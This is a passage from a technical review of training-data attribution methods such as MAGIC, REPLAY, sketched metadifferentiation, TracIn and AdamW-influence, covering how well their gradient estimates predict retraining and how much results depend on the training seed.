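2. For each step from the last to the first, restore $s_t$ and its batch, and differentiate that single update. This gives $\beta_t$, the effect of the data weights through step $t$, and $\Delta_t$, the effect of a change in the state just before that step.
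3. Add up all the $\beta_t$ to get one score per example.

For plain SGD, the entry of $\beta_t$ for example $z$ is $-\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^\top \Delta_{t+1}$, and $\Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, \Delta_{t+1}$. This matches the product formula except for the sign, because lowering a weight has the opposite effect to raising it. The Hessian is exact, so an effect can grow where the loss curves downward. The same procedure works for AdamW without a separate derivation, because it differentiates the AdamW update.

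The summing in the last step discards timing information only if the model trained on an example more than once. In a single pass through the data, each example has one nonzero entry, at the step where the model trained on it. With several passes, researchers can get a score for each use by keeping the $\beta_t$ separate. But measuring the effect at another horizon requires a new backward calculation from that point.

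Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0. A gradient method computes the exact derivative at weight 1, but it only approximates the effect of removal, by extending a straight line with that slope to weight 0. The approximation gets worse as researchers remove more data.

#### Recovering the training states

The backward calculation needs every training state in reverse order. With 32-bit numbers, one state of the arithmetic model takes about 1.8 gigabytes, so storing all 91,553 states would take about 167 terabytes. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the REPLAY algorithm, which saves a few states and recomputes the others when it needs them.

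REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then replays the last segment, dividing it into $k$ smaller segments in the same way. After enough divisions, it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through the corresponding training steps, deletes the states, and moves to the steps before them.

For a run of $T$ steps, this takes about $k \log_k T$ saved states and $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, plus the differentiation itself. The arithmetic model would need about 34 saved states and 18 runs with $k = 2$, or about 138 states (roughly 250 gigabytes) and 4 runs with $k = 46$. A 100-step window needs no recomputation if all its states, about 180 gigabytes, can be stored.

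The replayed states must match the original ones, so REPLAY needs deterministic training, with the data order and every other source of randomness fixed. *MAGIC* reports that, for each test measurement, REPLAY takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a small image classifier, this came to 15 minutes on one GPU.

#### The smoothness requirement

A derivative is useful only if the final loss responds smoothly to the data weights. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of standard training routines are often infinite or of little use. They measure smoothness by training three times, with the weights $w$ unchanged, shifted a little way in a direction $u$, and shifted twice as far:

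$$S = \left| \frac{f(w + 2hu) - 2f(w + hu) + f(w)}{h^2} \right|$$

where $f$ is the final test loss and $h$ the size of the shift. If a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 and a shift of 0.2 raises it by 0.02, then $S$ is 0 and a straight line fits perfectly. If the larger shift lowers the loss by 0.03 instead, $S$ is 5, and the slope at the start says little about what happens further away.

Researchers can often modify a training routine to make it smoother, though finding the right modification may take some work. The scores then apply to the modified run, which is fine for a new experiment but a serious limitation when explaining a model already trained in the standard way.

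*MAGIC* also describes a simpler workaround, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The data from those steps gets no scores. The arithmetic model's first correct answers, at step 2,114, would still fall within the part of training that can be scored, but this workaround could not test a claim about the very beginning of training.

### Sketched metadifferentiation

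MAGIC needs a separate backward calculation for every test measurement. Running one for each of the arithmetic model's 200 test problems would take as much computation as 600 to 1,000 training runs. One calculation is enough for their average loss, because the average is a single measurement, but it doesn't show which training examples helped with which problem.

A method from September 2026 lies between these extremes. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) run REPLAY on a limited number of weighted combinations of the test losses. They then approximate each problem's scores as closely as they can from the measured combinations.

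Suppose two training examples have scores of $(3, 1)$ on one test problem and $(1, 3)$ on another. Computing the scores once, on the sum of the two losses, gives $(4, 4)$. The multiple of $(4, 4)$ closest to either set of scores is $(2, 2)$, so both examples appear equally important to both problems. The error would be small if the two problems depended on the training data in nearly the same way.

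Finding the closest match seems to require the unknown scores. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a second calculation, which runs forwards through training and estimates how the final parameters would move if the data weights changed in proportion to the scores just measured. Comparing that movement with the gradient of each test loss gives the missing quantity for all the problems at once.

Two rules for choosing the combinations are MAGE and SPELL. MAGE is designed to recover the scores as closely as possible, so test problems with large scores count for more. SPELL weights every problem equally and is designed to achieve a high LDS, so it is better for predicting the effects of removals on many separate problems. The number of combinations determines how much compute both methods need, and both are less accurate than a separate MAGIC calculation for each problem.

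Like MAGIC, the sketched version normally gives one score per example. If each use of an example in training had its own weight, the same algorithm would give a separate score for each use.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it stores | Cost | Optimizer | Separate score for each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | A few checkpoints | Gradients of all training and test examples at each checkpoint | SGD; other optimizers need a changed formula | One term per checkpoint, whether or not the model used the example near it |
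| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | The cost of influence functions times the number of checkpoints | SGD, with an extension to optimizers that rescale gradients | One per segment |
| Data value embedding | A compressed vector for every use of every example | Saving gradients during training, then one backward calculation for all tests | SGD | Yes, for each use and for several horizons |
| AdamW-influence | The same vectors; the calculation also needs AdamW's two averages at each step | About three times the backward calculation of data value embedding | AdamW | Yes, for each use |
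| MAGIC | A limited number of full training states | Three to five times the cost of training, for each test measurement | Any with differentiable updates, if training is smooth | Available for each use, but normally summed |
| Sketched metadifferentiation | Training states and the measured combinations | One backward and one forward calculation per combination | Same as MAGIC | Normally summed |

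## How well gradient estimates predict retraining

Gradient estimates predict retraining well when few steps separate the data from the measurement, the learning rate is low, and the formula matches the optimizer that trained the model. On a pretraining run of about 30,000 steps, the most exact method did little better than chance.

### Removing an image from one pass or from all

Wang and colleagues tested data value embedding on a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked 100 training images at random and retrained without each one, leaving it out of either only the last pass through the data or every pass. To predict the effect of leaving an image out of every pass, they summed its scores from all the passes. The predictions correlated strongly with the measured changes in both experiments, whether training lasted three passes or ten.

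The influence function gives each image a single score, so it makes the same prediction for both experiments. Its scores were also only weakly related to the measured effects in either one.

For a convolutional network (the usual design for images) trained for ten passes, data value embedding's estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with retraining when an image was removed from only the last pass, and 0.68 when it was removed from all ten. This drop is expected because removing an image from every pass is a larger change, and the method has to track the effects of the image's early uses through more training steps.

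The test conditions favoured the method. The researchers trained the networks with plain SGD, which the formula assumes, and for the main network they used full gradients instead of compressed ones. When they removed an image from only one pass, it was always the last pass. The test therefore shows that the method can estimate the effect of a late removal, but not that it can estimate how much more or less the same image would have mattered earlier.

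Methods that ignore timing can still find relevant text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods in *Under the Influence* by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, with 68 million to 5.6 billion training tokens. The texts the methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

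### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of these methods into three levels. Config-level errors occur when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the one that ran, such as the wrong optimizer or learning-rate schedule. Algorithm-level errors come from the method's approximations, chiefly the assumption that the altered run departs linearly from the real one. System-level errors come from rounding and from GPUs that don't repeat a calculation exactly, and they also affect retraining.

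To measure the errors, the researchers retrained four kinds of model, each time leaving one example out of one step. The smallest was a digit classifier with about 13,000 parameters, trained for 78 steps. The largest was Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 512 instructions with example answers. They trained all the models with AdamW and compared AdamW-influence with the SGD formula behind data value embedding. These are the rank correlations with the measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison:

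| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Small digit network | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional digit network | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional digit network | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

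Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every case, including when the optimizer was SGD. For the small digit network trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula scored 0.71 and AdamW-influence scored 0.05.

On the digit network, the method was most accurate at a learning rate of 0.00001 because training at that rate hardly changed the network. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a parameter could move by only about 0.0008 in 78 steps. At 0.001, a common setting for AdamW, even the matched formula reached only 0.21. The GPT-2 result is more encouraging, since 0.00001 is a realistic learning rate for fine-tuning.

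The Llama scores may also be somewhat inflated, because they pool removals from steps with different learning rates. The learning rate was set to rise for 100 steps, but the run had only 64 (512 examples in batches of eight), so the rate rose throughout. This doesn't explain the gap between the two formulas, because both use the same schedule.

### Learning rate and horizon

Once the optimizer matched, nearly all the remaining error in the digit network came from the straight-line approximation. Each step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate over the rest of training.

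Deng and colleagues could rank the examples within each step for the two digit networks, so these networks show both effects clearly. The ranking was better at lower learning rates and towards the end of the run, when fewer steps remained. For the last few steps, it was almost perfect at all three learning rates they compared. A method can therefore be reliable for late data but close to useless for early data in the same run.

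The GPT-2 results suggest that lengthening the run lowers the correlation more when the learning rate is higher. Doubling the number of 256-token blocks from 512 to 1,024 lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33, but at 0.00001 it fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

TracIn leaves out the later training steps, so it is accurate only at the shortest horizons. *RL-IF* (2026) compared TracIn with leave-one-out retraining in reinforcement learning, replaying the recorded attempts so that the data stayed the same. TracIn matched the measured effects well at a horizon of 1 but missed the longer-term effects at horizons up to 5. A method that followed the later updates lost accuracy much more slowly as the horizon grew.

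A longer horizon therefore captures more of an example's real effect but also adds more error. Deng and colleagues found signs of this trade-off when they used the scores to choose training data. At every step, they scored 64 candidate images by predicted benefit $K$ steps later and trained on the 32 that scored highest. Of the four values of $K$ they tried, the best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

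#### Estimating the error without retraining

The same researchers derived an estimate of how wrong each score is likely to be. For one parameter at one step, the new error is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t \left( \frac{\|\dot\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{v_t}} + \frac{(H_t \dot\theta_t)^2}{v_t} \right)$$

where $\dot\theta_t$ is the estimated displacement of all the parameters and $v_t$ is AdamW's running average of squared gradients for that parameter. In the second term, $H_t\dot\theta_t$ stands for that parameter's entry. Adding this up over the remaining steps gives an error estimate for each example. The calculation reuses quantities from AdamW-influence and needs only one extra product of a Hessian and a vector at each step.

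On both digit networks, at two learning rates each, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error across all 4,992 training examples, so researchers could use it to choose which scores to check by retraining. However, both terms grow with the square of the displacement, so an example that moves the parameters twice as far gets four times the estimated error. A large estimate may therefore only reflect a large effect. The estimate also measures error in the parameters, and the error in a particular test loss may be larger or smaller.

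### MAGIC on short runs

*MAGIC* removes two of these problems by differentiating the actual optimizer and using the exact Hessian, but it still relies on the straight-line approximation. *MAGIC* tested this approximation by removing a random 1 per cent of the training data from the whole run and retraining with everything else fixed. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, the mean correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

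The predicted losses were also close in size to the true ones. The correlation fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20 per cent, as expected of a linear approximation.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each share of data removed. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached 0.91 with 1 per cent removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. On a 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned from a fixed checkpoint on simple stories, it reached more than 0.99 at both shares. The effect of removing data evidently stays close to linear up to a larger share in some training runs than in others.

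The sketched methods need less computation but lose much of this accuracy. Chen and colleagues used 500 test measurements, for which MAGIC needs 500 backward calculations. The LDS values below are with 1 per cent of the training data removed.

| Method | Backward calculations | CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
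| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

With a tenth of the backward calculations, SPELL kept a little under two-fifths of MAGIC's score.

Another success comes from *Small edits, large models* (2026), which used MAGIC to score documents in ten fine-tuning runs. In every run, the predictions ranked five random removals correctly. Five removals can be ranked in 120 ways, so a single perfect ranking could be luck, but ten out of ten is too unlikely to be luck. According to the paper, scores from a single seed may still contain noise that this check does not reveal, because each check uses the same run as the scores.

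These experiments removed data from the whole run, so none of them tests timing. The CIFAR-10 model, for instance, made twelve passes through its data, and an accurate prediction of the total effect doesn't show that the estimates for each pass were right.

### A full pretraining run

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch. Their full-run test used a smaller version of the arithmetic model, with 86 million parameters and 30,518 training steps.

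The backward calculation carries one vector from the last step to the first, and the length of that vector grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over the whole run this compounds to a factor of

$$1.004^{30518} \approx 10^{53} \quad \text{to} \quad 1.005^{30518} \approx 10^{66}$$

A standard 32-bit number cannot exceed about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A vector that starts with length 1 would reach that limit after about 22,200 steps at the lower rate and 17,800 at the higher one, and the calculation would break down with 8,300 to 12,700 steps left. In the actual calculation, 44.7 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Because the calculation runs backwards through training, these were presumably the scores of the earliest blocks of text, which are the ones that matter for a claim about early training.

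A number format with a wider range would avoid the overflow, but the scores would still be useless. The largest finite score was $5.5 \times 10^{30}$, which would mean that removing one block of text changes the loss by that amount. Real losses are at most a few units.

The researchers then limited the length of the vector during the backward calculation, a step called clipping. This made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each LDS was computed from twelve removals. The correlation between two unrelated lists of that length has a standard deviation of 0.30, so neither result differs clearly from zero. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, though a method with a true correlation of 0.9 would very rarely score this low.

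Clipping can't fix the estimate, because it changes the vector's length at only some steps, which distorts the comparison between early and late data. It also leaves the straight-line approximation in place, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues think the low scores are probably caused by that approximation's errors accumulating over the run.

They also tried to make the training itself smoother. AdamW divides by $\sqrt{v}$, whose slope is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$. For $v = 10^{-12}$ the slope is 500,000, so a tiny change in the gradients can produce an enormous derivative. Adding a constant of $10^{-6}$ under the root lowers the slope to about 500. In short windows, MAGIC gave infinite or undefined scores without the constant and an LDS of 0.96 with it. Models trained with larger constants, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$, solved none of the 200 arithmetic problems. No setting they tried gave stable scores for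 the full run while still allowing the model to learn arithmetic.

### Short windows

Over short stretches the same method worked well. The researchers restarted training from saved checkpoints, scored only the data in the new steps, and measured the loss at the end of the window. Each removal took out 1 per cent of the blocks. These are some of the results for the 86-million-parameter models:

| Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
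|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

The pattern fits a limit on the horizon, but batch size and the number of steps both changed across the experiments. Another window, with only 64 blocks per step, scored 0.08. If it trained on the same amount of data as the 25-step windows, it lasted 200 steps, so either the small batches or the longer horizon could have caused the failure. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did not run 100 steps of 512 blocks at this model size, which would have separated the two explanations, and they decline to name either as the main factor. The digit networks are better evidence for a horizon limit because the estimates' accuracy changed within a single run at a fixed batch size.

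The arithmetic model itself was tested in the four 100-step windows described earlier, with 512 blocks per step. The median LDS over eight test problems was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the one that began at step 2,114, when the model was just starting to give correct answers. In the smaller models, however, attribution accuracy was lowest before the first correct answers, at 0.61, and rose to 0.93 once the ability was present, so attribution is not always hardest while an ability is forming.

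A simple alternative, which multiplies each block's gradient by the gradient of the test loss at the start of the window, failed on the same removals. This is essentially one term of TracIn. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 in six windows, while MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99. The simple scores still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so a plausible ranking is weak evidence that a method is accurate. The researchers also planned to test SOURCE, but it exceeded a 24-hour limit while still processing its first segment.

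Training made two passes over 25,600 blocks in each window, and each block's score adds its two uses together. A good LDS therefore supports a claim about the window as a whole, but not about a particular step inside it.

The scores also explain changes in loss, and the loss can fall without the model solving more problems. Across the windows the researchers checked, the number of solved problems rose by at most seven out of 200, and the main rise in accuracy came later.

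### Why MAGIC can succeed and fail

The near-perfect results for MAGIC and the failure on the full pretraining run are compatible, because the training runs were very different. The CIFAR-10 model trained for 600 steps. At the growth rate measured in the pretraining run, its backward vector would have become 11 to 20 times longer, which a computer can handle easily. The language models in the successful tests started from pretrained checkpoints, and for Gemma-2B the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. The 86-million-parameter model started from random parameters and changed far more.

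The amount of data removed does not explain the difference, since it was 1 per cent in both the successful tests and the failed windows. Overflow does not explain all of it either. The 400-step window scored −0.08, yet at the measured rate the vector would grow only five- to sevenfold in 400 steps, which is too little to cause overflow. The straight-line approximation presumably failed there.

No single number of steps is safe for every training run. MAGIC worked across 600 steps on CIFAR-10 but failed across 400 in the arithmetic experiments. Its reliability depends on how smoothly the final loss responds to the data weights, which in turn depends on the model, batch size, learning rate and optimizer. Anyone using MAGIC on a new kind of run needs to check its estimates by retraining with some data removed, for as many steps as the claim covers.

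### Whole families of data

Claims about timing are often about a kind of data, such as worked examples, rather than individual blocks. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues therefore checked which families supplied the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks and the most harmful 5 per cent. They divided each family's share of those blocks by its share of all the data, so chance would give a value of 1. For the window starting at step 2,114, the table compares these values with the results of the deletion experiment that branched from the same checkpoint. The last column shows how many more or fewer problems the model solved than the 148 it solved after random deletion.

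| Family | Among most helpful | Among most harmful | Change when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | −148 |
| Isolated sums and products | 2.14 | 2.16 | −22 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | −9 |
| Solutions in words | 1.21 | 1.23 | −4 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | +15 |

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by their share of the most helpful blocks as by how much harm deleting them did. But they also rank in that order by their share of the most harmful blocks. The values show that worked examples moved the loss strongly in both directions, but not whether that family helped overall.

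MAGIC would predict the effect of deleting a family by summing the scores of the family's blocks. The average score for each family was small and changed sign from one window to another, so the scores did not indicate that learning would stop without worked examples. They were not designed for such a large change. The deletion removed an eighth of the data and lasted for eight passes, while the validation removed 1 per cent over 100 steps.

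The 86-million-parameter models gave a similar result with a smaller gap. Deleting worked examples left the model solving none of the problems, compared with 45 after random deletion. Deleting isolated sums and products reduced the number solved by about nine, a fall too small to distinguish from chance with three seeds. Worked examples share a format with the test, which may partly explain both their scores and the deletion results.

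### Causes before the window

Gradient estimates can also be accurate for the part of training they cover but miss a cause that came before it. For example, the pair of models described earlier, one pretrained on code and the other on web text, solved 130 and 26 problems respectively after the same arithmetic training. MAGIC predicted the effects of removing data from the arithmetic phase very well for both models, with LDS values of 0.995 and 0.996. Worked examples were prominent among the most helpful and most harmful blocks in both, and deleting the worked examples reduced the number of problems each model solved to zero.

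Someone who studied only the arithmetic phase would therefore find much the same explanation for two very different results. The text that caused the difference came before the window, so it received no score. The method correctly estimates the effect of changing data within the window, but testing the earlier cause requires changing the pretraining text, as the researchers did.

### From a new continuation to the original run

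The four windows of the arithmetic model were continuations on new text, not replays of the original steps. Their high LDS values therefore support claims about those continuations but not about what caused the original model's first correct answers.

MAGIC may also be less accurate on the original batches, which held 64 blocks instead of 512. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues report only one window with 64-block batches, the one in the smaller model that scored 0.08.

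The missing test would need fairly little compute. A researcher would restore the full training state at step 2,114, replay the next 100 original batches, and compute the MAGIC scores for those steps. Removing 1 per cent of the data would mean removing 64 of 6,400 blocks. Retraining once for each of 48 such removals would take 4,800 steps, about 5 per cent of the original run.

A good result would support a claim about those 100 steps and the loss at the end of them. The claim that worked examples mattered between steps 1,500 and 2,700 covers 1,200 steps. Scoring the examples in twelve separate 100-step windows would show their effect within each window, but not whether those effects lasted until step 2,700 or the end of training. To find that out, the researcher would still have to remove the examples and continue the run.

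## Whether a timing result belongs to one run or to the training recipe

Suppose the researcher runs that longer test and finds that the finished arithmetic model fails the test problems if trained without the worked examples from steps 1,500 to 2,700. The result holds for one training run. A number called the seed determines each run's random initial parameters and the random order of its data. With another seed, the model might learn two-step arithmetic from other examples, or at another time.

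A researcher can ask what a particular model would have been like without certain training data, or what models trained by the same recipe would be like on average without that data.

### How training randomness limits a prediction

*MAGIC* separates these two questions by splitting the error of a prediction. Let $f(w)$ be the loss of a model trained on the data that the weights $w$ select, and $\hat f(w)$ the predicted loss. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

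$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\right] = \underbrace{\left(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\right)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\right]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The reducible error measures how far the prediction is from the average loss over seeds, so a better method can lower it. The irreducible error is the variance of the loss between seeds, which is the same for every method. Suppose three equally likely seeds give losses of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 with some blocks of text removed. The best single prediction is 0.12, and its average squared error is still about 0.00027.

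If the researcher fixes the initial parameters and the data order, and the system repeats calculations exactly, each choice of data produces exactly one loss. The irreducible error is then zero, so a perfect prediction is possible.

Perfect predictions for single runs would also answer the question about the recipe, because a researcher could average them over many seeds. Each seed would need a new training run and a new attribution calculation. The average alone can't predict a particular run, because an average of 0.12 doesn't show whether that run would have reached 0.10 or 0.14.

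An average can also hide large differences between runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, compare two examples whose removal has the same average effect. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 per cent, while removing the second raises it by 1 per cent in a tenth of runs. They propose measuring influence by how easily someone could tell, from the results of training, whether the example had been in the data. If the results are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both cases, this measure is the difference in means divided by that standard deviation. For a removal that raises the loss by 0.01 when the standard deviation is 0.02, the score is 0.5. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, applied to one run, would then detect the removal only 13 per cent of the time.

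Removing a training example can change how much predictions vary between runs more than it changes their average. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more across the retrained models.

A new shuffle changes the batch at step 2,000, so a claim about timing that applies to the whole training recipe has to be about a position in training, such as the average effect of a text when the model trains on it around step 2,000. Panda and colleagues trained a small digit classifier twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. Existing attribution methods gave the first image a high score in the original order and a much lower one after the swap. Panda and colleagues treat this difference as an inconsistency, which is reasonable for deciding which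 data to delete, but it may be a real effect of timing. Their own method could not show such an effect because it pools measurements from all the steps of a run.

### Which results carry over to other runs

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues compared MAGIC's rankings of the same blocks of text across several training runs of an 86-million-parameter model. Rankings from runs with different seeds correlated at 0.00 to 0.08. When the researchers instead changed the batch size, the optimizer or the constant under AdamW's square root, the correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. The top 5 per cent of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

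The effect of a single block seems to depend on the run. Inaccurate scores are probably not the main reason for this variation, since MAGIC predicted the results of retraining well in tests with larger batches and with the other optimizer. The effect also depends on the test problem, as rankings for different problems within one window had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.42.

Patterns by family did recur across seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, with worked examples and isolated sums and products over-represented at both extremes. This is possible because a family's share of the extremes depends on how widely its scores vary, not on which of its blocks score highest. But in fully trained 86-million-parameter models, web text became more prominent. The researchers attribute this to the web text being new to those models, which had already trained on all the arithmetic.

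The deletion experiment is better evidence that a family helps, and its individual results show how much the seed matters. After random deletion, the three continuations solved 143, 146 and 155 problems. That spread is far too small to explain the collapse when worked examples were deleted. When the solutions in words were deleted, the totals were 142, 143 and 146. If the spread stayed the same, it would take about ten seeds per condition for such a small difference from random deletion to be twice its standard error.

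All these continuations started from the same checkpoint, at step 2,114. They therefore show what this partly trained model would become on average, which is a broader result than one about a single run but a narrower one than a result about the training recipe. A model with different initial parameters might respond differently.

### Branching one checkpoint into several runs

Researchers can measure how much a model's outcome still depends on chance after a given checkpoint. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers to a chosen step, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with a different data order and different random distortions of the images. They then mixed the parameters of the two finished copies in varying proportions:

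$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta^{(1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

If both copies misclassify 8 per cent of images and an equal mixture of the two misclassifies 40 per cent, the barrier between them is 32 percentage points. The researchers called a network stable if the highest barrier was below 2 points, meaning that both copies ended in the same low-error region. They averaged over three sets of initial parameters and three data orders for each.

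| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a much larger collection | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies that branch late have less time to move apart, which alone could have produced this result. The researchers therefore repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-20, training every copy for a full-length run after the branch, and the results were indistinguishable.

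Two copies in the same region can still give different answers on individual images. Copies in different regions can be equally accurate overall. ResNet-20's accuracy varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between initialisations, but mixing copies that had branched at the start of training produced a network no better than guessing. A claim about overall accuracy may therefore hold for every seed even if a claim about a particular answer does not.

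In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained both copies on the same batches in the same order and made one small change to one copy's parameters. In ResNet-20, changing a single parameter at the start sent the copies to different regions. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through training, only changes of about a tenth of the scale of the initial parameters produced any barrier.

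Removing an example from the first few steps also changes the parameters slightly, so restarts from very early in training especially need comparison branches that alter irrelevant text.

Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as a linear approximation would predict. This suggests that MAGIC's enormous scores on the full pretraining run came from the approximation and not from any real sensitivity of that size. However, ResNet-20 and the arithmetic model are very different networks.

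Language models may not become steadily more stable as pretraining continues. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, the last checkpoint was the least stable. Fine-tuning OLMo on mathematics problems also showed that longer pretraining can reduce stability. We therefore can't rely on the image results to identify the point in training after which a language model's seed stops mattering.

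### Repeated pretraining runs

Testing the effect of different initial parameters requires complete runs from several seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size. With the original models, this gives ten runs per size, each with 143,000 steps and 154 checkpoints.

The broad changes mostly came at similar times across runs. The researchers computed summary statistics of the parameters at each checkpoint and used a statistical model to divide every run into phases. For the 160-million-parameter models, the boundaries came at about 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000 steps, with a spread between seeds of at most 1,600 steps. The largest models were much less consistent. Their first boundary averaged 18,000 steps with a spread of 22,600, even after excluding two runs that had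 gone wrong.

Those two runs had sudden spikes in the loss and ended with unusually low scores. A researcher who had trained only one of them might have thought that it had trained normally.

Individual answers varied more between seeds than dates did. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, to measure how often models with different seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which means that two models agree on about 62 per cent of questions if there are four options and answers are evenly spread. The recipe can therefore determine when accuracy rises, even if when a model learns a particular answer may depend on the run.

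Changing the seed normally changes both the initial parameters and the data order. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, also released 160-million-parameter variants that change only one of the two, with three runs each. Researchers can use these to test whether a shift in timing comes from the data order. But the training software shuffles documents before joining them and cutting the text into sequences, so runs with different data orders train on different sequences. Researchers can therefore match documents across those runs, but not individual training examples.

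*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used these variants to study which subjects moved a model most towards its final parameters at each stage. The pattern over time was very similar between runs that differed only in their initial parameters, and slightly less similar between runs that differed only in data order. With three runs of each kind, this is weak evidence that data order matters more.

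However, the pattern changed with model size. Among the examples that contributed least, those about science and computing became more common during training at 160 million parameters but less common at 410 million. A timing pattern can thus hold across seeds at one size and reverse at another. Nishida and colleagues estimated these contributions from gradients, without removing any data, so the agreement between seeds does not confirm a causal claim.

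### How many runs the published results rest on

Several of the causal results come from a single pretraining run, even where the researchers repeated the continuations.

| Result | Runs behind it |
|---|---|
| Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues: accuracy of MAGIC in the arithmetic model's four windows | One pretraining run, one seed per window |
| Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues: effect of deleting a family of data | One pretraining run, three seeds from step 2,114 |
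| Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues: failure of the clipped full-run scores | Two seeds |
| Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues: advantage of code over web text before arithmetic | One model of each kind |
| Nadkarni and colleagues: documents needed to learn facts in a window | One original run per model size, three to five repeats |
| Lee, Smith and colleagues: effect of extra weighting on induction | One set of initial parameters and one data order |
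| van der Wal and colleagues: dates of training phases | Ten seeds at four sizes, eight at the fifth |
| Nishida and colleagues: subjects that contribute at each stage | Three seeds at two sizes, one run at four others |

The repeats in the deletion and fact experiments show that the results were not due to chance in a single continuation. We can't tell from them whether another pretraining run would need the same data at the same stage.

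### Choosing between the two answers

Rege recommends that researchers decide what quantity they want to estimate before choosing a method. After an incident with a deployed model, they usually want to know about that model. Suppose it gives dangerous instructions, but only one seed in twenty produces a model that does. Removing the text responsible might lower the rate among newly trained models from 5 per cent to zero. That is a small change on average, but without the text the deployed model would not have given the instructions. An exact replay could show this directly, whereas retraining with new seeds would mostly produce models that never had the problem.

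If the developer then wants to fix the problem by training a new model, they need a result that holds for the recipe. The new run will probably have a different seed, and its ranking of text blocks may be almost unrelated to the old run's. Deleting the blocks that ranked highest in the old run could leave the new model just as likely to misbehave.

The same goes for choosing a training recipe. Rankings of individual blocks from one run are close to useless, while effects of whole families of data are more promising if they recur across seeds. A developer who can afford only one run of the largest model has to look for such effects in smaller models. But Nishida and colleagues found a reversal between 160 and 410 million parameters, so agreement across seeds is not enough to justify applying a timing result to a larger model.

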